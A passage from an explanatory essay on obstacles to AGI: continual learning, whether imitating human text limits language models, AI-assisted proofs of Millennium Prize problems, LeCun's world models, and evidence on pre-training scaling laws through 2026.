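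Patel argues that none of this amounts to learning as an employee learns. He imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes notes for the next student, who has to play from those alone. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Patel sees the same problem when he works on a draft with a model. It starts to make good suggestions after he has rewritten a few paragraphs, but when the session ends it loses what it had learned about his taste. Summaries lose details too, and Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find because the summary had left out the reason for it.

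Patel also doesn't think that retraining is an adequate substitute. His human editors improved by noticing small things, and he didn't have to build a separate training environment for each part of their work. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pointed out that AI companies were paying for environments in which models could practise using web browsers and Excel. He said this was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't.

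People at Anthropic have defended both kinds of substitute. Trenton Bricken told Patel in 2025 that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on each white-collar job to automate it within about five years. Patel replied that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier at all. He argued that pre-training and reinforcement learning already give a model broad skills that carry over to new tasks, and that a long prompt can supply the details of a particular job. That month he also suggested to Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that leaving out continual learning might be one way to keep AI safe.

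Amodei's view is plausible for work that fits in a prompt. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes a person about 50 hours to read. The ARC-AGI-3 results in the last section show that a model can work out an unfamiliar game without changing its weights. This is learning in any ordinary sense, although it lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. The saxophone is a slightly unfair example, because playing one is a physical skill that people can barely put into words, whereas an accountant's firm can write down most of its rules.

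Patel's argument is stronger for jobs that take months to master. Fifty hours of reading is little more than a working week, and a video editor's judgment comes largely from watching and listening. Byrnes makes a more technical objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, from March 2026. Studying a new field for a year changes a person's brain. To match this by imitation, a model with fixed weights would have to simulate a year of some other system's learning through its ordinary processing of the prompt, which he thinks is hopeless in practice. He allows that a program might work if it repeatedly collected data and ran gradient descent on it, but says the learning would then come from that program and not from imitation. His objection is therefore to fixed weights, and such a program would still be deep learning.

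Patel's dilemma is less convincing. Many copies of a model can share the same training, so teaching it Excel in advance may be worthwhile even if each copy could learn it on the job. People can learn on the job too, and they still spend years in school before they start work.

### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training lets gradient descent continue while a model is in use. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle's own examples, plus altered versions of them, before it answered. The model solved 53% of the public puzzles. Each puzzle got its own set of changes to the weights, which avoided forgetting but also meant that nothing the model learned from one puzzle was available for the next.

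Other researchers use the idea to compress long documents. The model takes small gradient steps as it reads, storing information from the text in its weights instead of keeping every token available to attention. A version by Arnuv Tandon and colleagues, from December 2025, had 3 billion weights and improved with longer text about as much as a standard transformer did. It ran 2.7 times as fast as the transformer on 128,000 tokens, but was much worse at finding one exact detail in the text.

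Google's best-known attempt at a model that keeps learning after training is Hope, described in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that a transformer's attention takes account of every new token at once, while its stored weights never change after training. Hope adds blocks that update at several speeds between these extremes. The fast blocks adapt to what the model has just read but soon lose it, while the slow ones retain it longer and can partly restore what the fast ones have lost.

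One of their tests is close to what Patel asks for, though on a small scale. The researchers gave models material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and asked for translations into English. When an ordinary model got both sets of material in its prompt, one after the other, it scored far lower than it had with each language separately. Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's separate scores. So something like forgetting can happen even within a prompt, and weights that change at different speeds can reduce it.

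Behrouz and colleagues also trained models with 1.3 billion weights from scratch. Averaged over eight tests of language and common sense, Hope scored 58.0%, an earlier test-time training design 55.6% and a standard transformer 53.4%. These scores show that a self-modifying network can still be a good language model, but they don't measure learning over months. The transformer remained far better at exact recall. On a test of finding the right item among several similar ones in 16,000 tokens of text, it scored 61.4% and Hope scored 14.8%. A variant of Hope that kept standard attention scored 60.8%, so a practical system would probably keep a verbatim record alongside its changing weights.

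A harder problem is deciding what to train on. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested whether a 7-billion-weight model could answer questions about a passage without the passage in its prompt. With no training on the passage, it got 32.7% right. Fine-tuning on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write its own study notes, and fine-tuning on those notes raised the score to 47.0%. But as the model was fine-tuned on more passages, its scores on earlier ones declined.

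At commercial scale, models' weights already change in response to use, but only narrowly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model several times a day on whether users accepted its suggestions. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted was 28% higher. Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day and can see whether each suggestion succeeded, so it gets far more feedback than any one employer could give. The model also learns what suits its users in general rather than any particular user. No laboratory appears to have published evidence of a leading general-purpose model that learns a job from its own work over months and keeps its other skills.

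### Whether deep learning could do it

Continual learning is a problem for deep learning as people now practise it, because forgetting and loss of plasticity occur in image classifiers and walking robots as well as in text networks. The evidence does not suggest that this is a limit in principle. Small changes to the training algorithm prevented loss of plasticity in small networks, and training on old and new data together prevents the most dramatic forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues say that forgetting is not "solved" and regard it as a natural result of compressing experience into a network of limited size. That would also apply to a brain, and people do forget a great deal. A useful system needs to forget slowly and keep what matters.

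The remaining difficulty is at least as much about learning from little data, discussed in the last section, as about forgetting. An editor may change how she works after one remark from her employer. A network that needed a thousand such remarks would fall short of her even if it never forgot anything, and most workplaces can't supply that many.

Patel thinks the problem will be solved fairly soon. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He expects partial versions of this ability first, and thinks the effects could be enormous because copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learned. Ordinary benchmarks may not show the early progress. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains that they measure how capable an agent is, not how much it learns. A better test would give an agent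 a long series of related tasks and compare its hundredth attempt with its first.

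## Is the obstacle that language models learn from human text?

According to two arguments, the limits of LLMs come from the training data rather than the learning method. One is that a system trained to imitate people cannot surpass them, and the other is that text contains too little about the physical world. Either could be right about LLMs without applying to deep learning as a whole, because developers can train deep networks on things other than human text.

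### Why imitation might have a ceiling

Sutton made the first argument in September 2025, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that LLMs are about "mimicking people", not working out what to do. In his view, a system can learn what is true or useful only if it gets feedback when it is wrong. Animals get this feedback from the results of their actions, but a language model's predictions in pre-training are checked only against what a person wrote next. He concluded that LLMs can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

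Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by running experiments, and the older texts didn't contain the results. Human ratings don't remove this limit either. A rater who judges a cake by its recipe may reject a good one because it sounds unpleasant, and only someone who eats the cake can correct the mistake.

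David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and the best evidence for the argument comes from its successors. AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi. It learned chess from about 44 million games against itself, again without any human games. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6. Human players have since adopted some of AlphaZero's ideas.

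To test imitation, the AlphaGo Zero project also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught program was playing better within a day of training. Both networks learned by gradient descent, so deep learning does not explain why the imitating network was weaker.

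### How firm the ceiling is

A model trained to imitate people can perform a little better than they do. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on online chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000. When it consistently played the moves to which it assigned the highest probability, it reached a rating of about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so picking the most popular move works like a vote. But a vote can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them.

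Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2023 that the author of a lab report only had to look at the result and write it down, whereas a model has to predict it from the description of the experiment. This weakens Sutton's distinction between predicting what people say and predicting what happens, at least for experiments that someone has run, because people often write about what happened.

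Patel replied to Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model's guess is checked against the text and its weights are then adjusted. He thinks human text gives models a starting point from which they can learn by experience, much as fossil fuels helped civilization develop even though they will run out. Sutton had already told him that the argument of *The Bitter Lesson* applies to this approach too, because researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into it.

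The history of Go programs supports Sutton, but Go is unusually easy to learn from scratch. One side wins every game, so even games between random players provide some information about which moves are good. In theorem proving, a network with random weights would produce nonsense and almost never earn a reward. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton cite, therefore began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated another hundred million with the help of software that checks proofs. Silver's new company intends to use no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. If that succeeds outside games and simulations, Patel's case for starting with text will look much weaker.

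In a debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski described how developers have raised the limit on what language models can do. A base model can at best match what people can produce in large quantities. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognize as good. Training on tasks with automatic checks, such as mathematics and code, doesn't depend on human judgment of each answer, so for those tasks the limit could be much higher.

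### Whether RL only sharpens the base model

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University challenged the idea that this kind of training takes LLMs beyond what they learned from text. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

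If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@256 therefore detects abilities that a model rarely displays.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After RL, the model solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 54%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves all ten, while the trained model solves only six.

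Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also tended to assign fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that RL had made the models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce, and had not taught them new reasoning. Training on the output of a stronger model, by contrast, did teach models to solve new problems.

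One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer by luck. Answers to AIME problems, which these tests often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would hit the right answer about 63% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its chain of thought was also correct, and on recent AIME problems the RL-trained model then stayed ahead at every k. However, they relied on another LLM to judge the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had read some solutions to the hardest problems themselves and found that the base models' reasoning was often valid. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a random program won't pass the test cases.

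Other researchers trained for longer or on different tasks. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia used RL to train a small model on a wide range of problems for more than 2,000 steps. On some logic puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model nearly always succeeded. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used RL to train it to apply two in a row. It became better at applying three or more, which it had not practised. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same problems did not produce this improvement.

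So the original finding describes the training runs that Yue and colleagues examined, not RL on language models in general. RL runs have also grown enormously since then, as a later section describes. The finding also has a conceptual problem. A model that gives every token some probability can produce any text, so even a network with random weights would solve everything given enough attempts. Raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two is hard to distinguish from learning a new skill.

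### Theorems from language models

A better test of the ceiling is whether LLMs can find things that no person knew. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level math problems, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected and slightly smaller set, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The models improved quickly, but the benchmark doesn't quite test whether they can discover something new, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew the answers.

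The models then began working on open problems. Many of their results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many had Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others might contain errors. Four results concern the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

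| Result | Who announced it, in 2026 | What others have checked | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in the Navier–Stokes equations if an outside force acts on it | OpenAI, September | The Lean proof | Full human understanding and Clay's review |
| Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI, October | Five physicists accepted the Lean version | The second half of the prize problem, on the "mass gap" |
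| The fluid result without an outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, using AI, November | No complete outside check | A file of numerical data |
| The Riemann hypothesis, on how prime numbers are distributed | Alpöge, using Claude, November | Both the statement and the proof in Lean | A proof that people can follow, and Clay's decision |

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough check. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean code, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* estimates is more than people had ever written in the language. A day later, two groups of specialists certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used an existing statement of the hypothesis that experts had already examined, confirmed with two independent tools that Alpöge's code proves exactly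 that statement, and ran the proof through several separate checkers. By December Clay had still not decided whether to award the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

OpenAI's fluid result is less settled. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the Clay institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled". But in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the written proof and the Lean proof differ. For instance, one estimate in the written version requires bounds on four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a short argument containing a wrong factorization, and it supplied a correct proof instead. A valid Lean proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. They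 don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

The newer fluid result, from Buckmaster and Alpöge, calls for more caution. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported in November that nobody could fully check it until the two released the missing data.

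### How far the theorems answer Sutton

If the Riemann proof holds up, a system built on a language model has helped produce something no one had written before. The claim that LLMs can only repeat or recombine what people have written would then be false, unless "recombine" is defined so broadly that it covers nearly all of mathematics.

People still contributed. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. OpenAI's fluid proof depended less on direct human guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 agents working under mathematicians' direction, and OpenAI says that they found the proof in about 88 hours. But OpenAI started the work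 after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the problems. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had learned from drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that it had not and that the drafts could not have influenced the result. This matters for more than credit, because a model that had seen the drafts would have been learning from human text again.

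The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans could have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no such foundation for proving the mass gap, and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". So the Yang–Mills proof is good evidence that a model can complete a very long and difficult research programme, but weaker evidence that it can invent one.

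Silver and Sutton could cite all this as support. They had said that human data alone could not supply new theorems, and they expected systems to find them by trial and error with a reliable check. A checker also makes rare successes useful, because if 10,000 agents each have a tiny chance of finding the right step, only one has to succeed. But the results fit less well with Sutton's stronger claim that LLMs start "in the wrong place", because these systems did start from human text. OpenAI also says its breakthroughs in mathematics began when it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which suggests that better pre-training contributed too.

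Sutton had already set mathematics apart in the 2025 interview, saying that working out the consequences of assumptions is computation, while the physical world "has to be learned". A participant in Demski's debate similarly said that LLMs might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know. Every theorem follows from axioms, so a system could in principle find it without observing anything. But the side effects of a new drug don't follow from any text, so reasoning can't replace the trial. An LLM could still design the trial and learn from its results, if somebody connected it to a laboratory and gave it a way to retain what it learned. Sutton has since said that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, which is a much milder judgment than calling them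 a dead end.

### Sixty terabytes of text and a hundred of sight

LeCun's argument starts with a comparison of quantities. A large LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumes that two million optic nerve fibres each carry about one byte per second, so the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

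or roughly 100 terabytes. In July 2026 he was still arguing that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

LeCun's comparison of how much data children and language models receive is weak evidence. In early 2024 he assumed that each optic nerve fibre carries ten bytes per second, which gave a four-year-old over 1,000 terabytes. By his method, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens come to about 108 terabytes, which roughly matches his later, lower estimate for the child. Children born blind also count against the comparison, though touch and hearing give them some of the same information.

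Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of the hundred terabytes repeat what the child has just seen. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a system can learn only from data with predictable structure. That is true, and a system would learn nothing from any amount of random noise. But it means the size of the data can't settle the argument.

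Deep networks can already learn from plenty of video, which could supply the visual experience that text lacks. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a video model developed under LeCun, on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The model's understanding is still nowhere near a four-year-old's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the video was low in resolution and the model couldn't touch or move anything. Still, it suggests that part of the problem is how networks learn, and not just what they learn from.

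People seldom write down what everyone can see or feel, such as how a towel hangs or how hard to grip an egg. A system that learned only from text would have to infer such things from passing mentions, and for some of them the text may not contain enough information.

### Predicting a description instead of the pixels

Next-token prediction works for text partly because the model can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens. It can't list every possible next frame of a video. If it tries to predict the exact pixels, it has to predict how each leaf on a tree will move, which is mostly impossible and rarely matters. A simple pixel predictor tends to average the possibilities and produce a blur.

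LeCun's JEPA predicts a description of the missing part instead. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor P, uses that list to guess the numbers for the hidden part, y, whose location z it knows. In simplified form,

loss = |P(E(x), z) − E′(y)|

where E′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder. If the encoder leaves the leaves out of its description, the predictor doesn't have to guess them. The danger is that the encoder could leave out everything. If it described every video as a row of zeros, the prediction would be perfect and worthless. V-JEPA guards against this by not letting gradient descent adjust E′ directly. E′ instead follows a running average of the encoder's earlier weights.

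There is some evidence that this teaches a network physics. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, for example because a ball vanished behind a screen. They checked which video gave the larger prediction error. On one test, V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time, while a model that predicted pixels and several multimodal LLMs did little better than chance. Even a V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video did better than chance. But on a harder test that Meta released that June, the video models of the time did about as well as guessing, while people found it easy.

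Meta gave V-JEPA 2 a predictor that takes a robot's actions into account, trained on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Given a picture of the goal, such as a cup in the right place, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements and chooses the one whose predicted description is closest to that of the goal. It makes the first movement, then plans again from a new camera image. In two laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and placed a cup 80% of the time and a box 65% of the time, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo, a robot model that imitates human demonstrations. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, needed pictures of the intermediate steps and was sensitive to the camera's position.

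### World models and robots so far

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing world models and has raised a reported $1 billion. AMI does not appear to have published any robot results that clearly surpass V-JEPA 2's, so it is still mainly evidence that investors will fund world models.

Other developers have demonstrated more, but not all of them have followed LeCun's approach. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates every frame of a scene that a user can move around in for a few minutes. In November 2025, World Labs, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, released a system that turns text, pictures or video into a three-dimensional scene. Genie 3's scenes are sharp and mostly consistent, which weakens LeCun's case against generating pixels. But a scene can be convincing without being accurate enough for a robot to plan in.

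Robots built on vision-language models have probably come further in practice. Developers take a model that has learned from text and pictures on the internet, add a part that produces movements, and train it on demonstrations. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed such a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. General web data helped it most with unfamiliar objects. A version from November 2025 also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections, which more than doubled its speed on some of the hardest tasks. It made espresso drinks for 13 hours in one day.

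These robots still need many demonstrations, work more slowly than people and handle only a small part of what a cleaner or a barista does. But they are evidence against the view that a system that starts from text can't learn to act in the physical world. They also combine the remedies both sides propose, since they add vision and experience to a model that began by imitating people.

LeCun's networks also learn by gradient descent. If AMI's models master physical tasks on which robots built on language models have stalled, that would strongly support his view that the limit lies in LLMs and not in deep learning. If they stall on the same tasks, despite different data and a different training objective, deep learning itself would become a more likely explanation. One company can fail for many reasons, so it would take several such failures to make a strong case against deep learning.

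## Has pre-training stopped paying off?

Some people expect AGI to be a long way off for a reason that has little to do with any particular weakness of LLMs. They think that developers can no longer improve the models much by pre-training bigger networks on more data. The usual phrase is that scaling has run out, and it can mean at least four things:

- The error no longer falls as the scaling law predicts.
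- The error still falls, but models gain no new abilities from it.
- Developers are running out of data or computing power.
- Bigger models are still better, but not by enough to justify their cost.

These claims need different evidence. A model can follow the scaling law exactly and still lose money, and a shortage of text would matter less if models could learn more from each page. News articles about a slowdown have often treated all four claims as one.

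### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known formula comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. In 2022 they trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this curve to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the log-perplexity, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The term with N is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the term with D is the extra error from limited data. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, so no amount of scaling would bring the loss below it.

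DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a model with ten times the weights and ten times the data needs a hundred times the compute.

| Weights | Tokens | Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Part above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
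| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 1.89 | 0.20 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

A hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that scaling can remove. The next hundredfold increase halves it again, lowering the loss by only 0.06 for a hundred times the money. The scaling law therefore predicts diminishing returns. A large new model that is only slightly better than the last one may be a bad investment, but it isn't evidence that the law has failed.

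The constants are less certain than they look. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, reconstructed the data from a figure in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their corrected version is

L = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.3478 + 2085.4/D^0.3658

With these constants, the same hundredfold increase takes the loss from 1.97 to 1.89 and removes about 56% of the reducible part instead of half. The overall result is similar, but the estimated floor is about 0.13 higher, which is as much as the whole gain from the hundredfold increase in the original formula. Researchers can predict the loss after the next increase in scale fairly well, but they know much less about the floor.

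### The same curve outside text

Scaling laws are older than LLMs. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how error fell with more training data in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They tested several kinds of network, including recurrent and convolutional ones. In each field the error followed a power law, like the data term in the DeepMind formula, though the exponents differed between fields.

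Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI extended this in 2020 to images, video, mathematics problems, and pictures paired with captions. In every case the loss followed a power law plus a constant. All their networks were transformers that predicted the next token, even when the tokens encoded parts of a picture, so the study varied little besides the type of data. Andy Jones made a bigger change in 2021, training programs in the style of AlphaZero to play the board game Hex with no human data. Each tenfold increase in compute raised their playing strength by about 500 points on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, until they approached perfect play.

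Deep learning in general therefore seems to have smooth but diminishing returns. A developer who switched from LLMs to video prediction or self-play would probably face a curve of the same shape, though it might start lower or fall faster. A shortage of human text, however, would be a problem only for systems that train on it.

### Reports of a slowdown in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg added that Google and Anthropic were also having trouble with their new models. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is no wall". The articles relied mostly on unnamed employees' impressions and gave no loss figures, so readers couldn't tell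 whether the scaling law no longer held or the models had merely fallen short of expectations.

Sutskever was more specific in a talk at the NeurIPS conference that December. He said pre-training as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing and data was not: "we have but one internet". His claim is about the supply of text, and it doesn't imply that the error stops falling while there is still new text to train on.

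OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model at the time and cost developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o. It scored 36.7% on the AIME mathematics competition, while o3-mini, a small and far cheaper OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.3%. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers less than five months after releasing it. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released that August, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first main version of GPT to use less than its predecessor.

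This is good evidence that in 2025 a bigger pre-training run was a worse use of money than spending the compute on RL and longer reasoning. It is weak evidence for the other claims. A company that stops building larger base models because another use of compute gives better results will not see much improvement in its base models, even if the scaling law still holds. Google reported a different experience that November. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of its Gemini project, said, also without giving figures, that the jump in pre-training from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as the team had ever seen, and that there were "no walls in sight".

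### OpenAI's measurements

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki published the missing figures, at least for OpenAI. The company had measured the log-perplexity of 13 base models on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. The table shows the values that OpenAI stated in words, along with one from Microsoft, which tested its own model on the same text. The third column converts each value into the average (geometric mean) probability that the model assigned to the correct next token.

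| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% | None stated |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |

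These small differences in loss add up over a long text. Between GPT-4 and the last model in the table, the loss fell by 0.15 per token, which comes to 15 over a passage of 100 tokens. The later model therefore typically gives the correct passage a probability about three million (e¹⁵) times as high.

Most of the improvement in OpenAI's base models since GPT-4 is recent. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3. There was a large fall between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, with a further gap to an unreleased internal model.

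GPT-4.5 is the exception to the plateau from 2023 to 2025. Mowshowitz notes that it scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. Its loss was therefore well below that of other models of its time, even though many people took it as proof that scaling had failed. OpenAI then went back to base models that predicted text less well but were cheaper to run. So the plateau was at least partly a commercial choice, and OpenAI's figures don't support the claim that bigger models had stopped reducing the loss.

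They don't confirm the scaling law either. Raschka, who reads the series as proof that pre-training is not plateauing, would still like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the loss fell as much as the law predicts for the compute used.

### Why the loss fell so fast in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the series. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

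The sevenfold ratio depends heavily on the earlier period, which combines one quick improvement with a long pause. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at most about a year apart, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them, so it was already falling at least half as fast as in 2026. The figures are therefore compatible with a modest speedup after a long pause, and the ratio overstates how unusual 2026 was.

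OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI systems doing some of the research, though it says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar account that makes the drop sound less like a new trend. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its technical problems and could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once, using a large stock of computers that it had not yet been able to exploit. The dates fit this account, because the newer base models followed the first improved one by five or six months, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw calls this the hypothesis that any more dramatic explanation has to beat, but doesn't claim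 to know that it is true.

It matters which account is right, because gains from a backlog stop once it is used up. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. Starting from 0.76, that would take about five or six months at the rate since February 2026, 12 to 16 months at the average rate since GPT-3.5 (about 0.06 a year), or about three years at the rate before 2026. The average since GPT-3.5 is probably the safest guide until OpenAI has published another year of data, because it includes both the pause and the recovery.

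Pachocki thinks that progress could instead speed up. After seeing open problems in mathematics solved one after another, he considers it conceivable that AI will produce a similar series of advances in pre-training research as soon as 2027, because researchers in this field have often missed simple ideas for years. The main difficulty, which he also mentions, is that deep learning research depends more on experiments than mathematics does. Testing a pre-training idea requires training a model, which takes longer than checking a proof in Lean.

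A falling loss doesn't show that size alone is responsible, either. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months. At that pace, about four and a half years of better algorithms would lower the loss as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI mentions both research and compute in its explanation but doesn't say how much each contributed. The numbers in the series are therefore compatible with the view of critics such as Sutskever, who said in 2025 that the field needed new ideas more than bigger runs.

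### How far to trust the numbers

OpenAI was the first company to publish such a series. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and the lead author of a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, published Anthropic's curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows pre-training loss falling over time at both companies. Anthropic uses its own test data, so readers can't compare the two companies' loss levels, but the evidence for the general direction no longer comes only from OpenAI.

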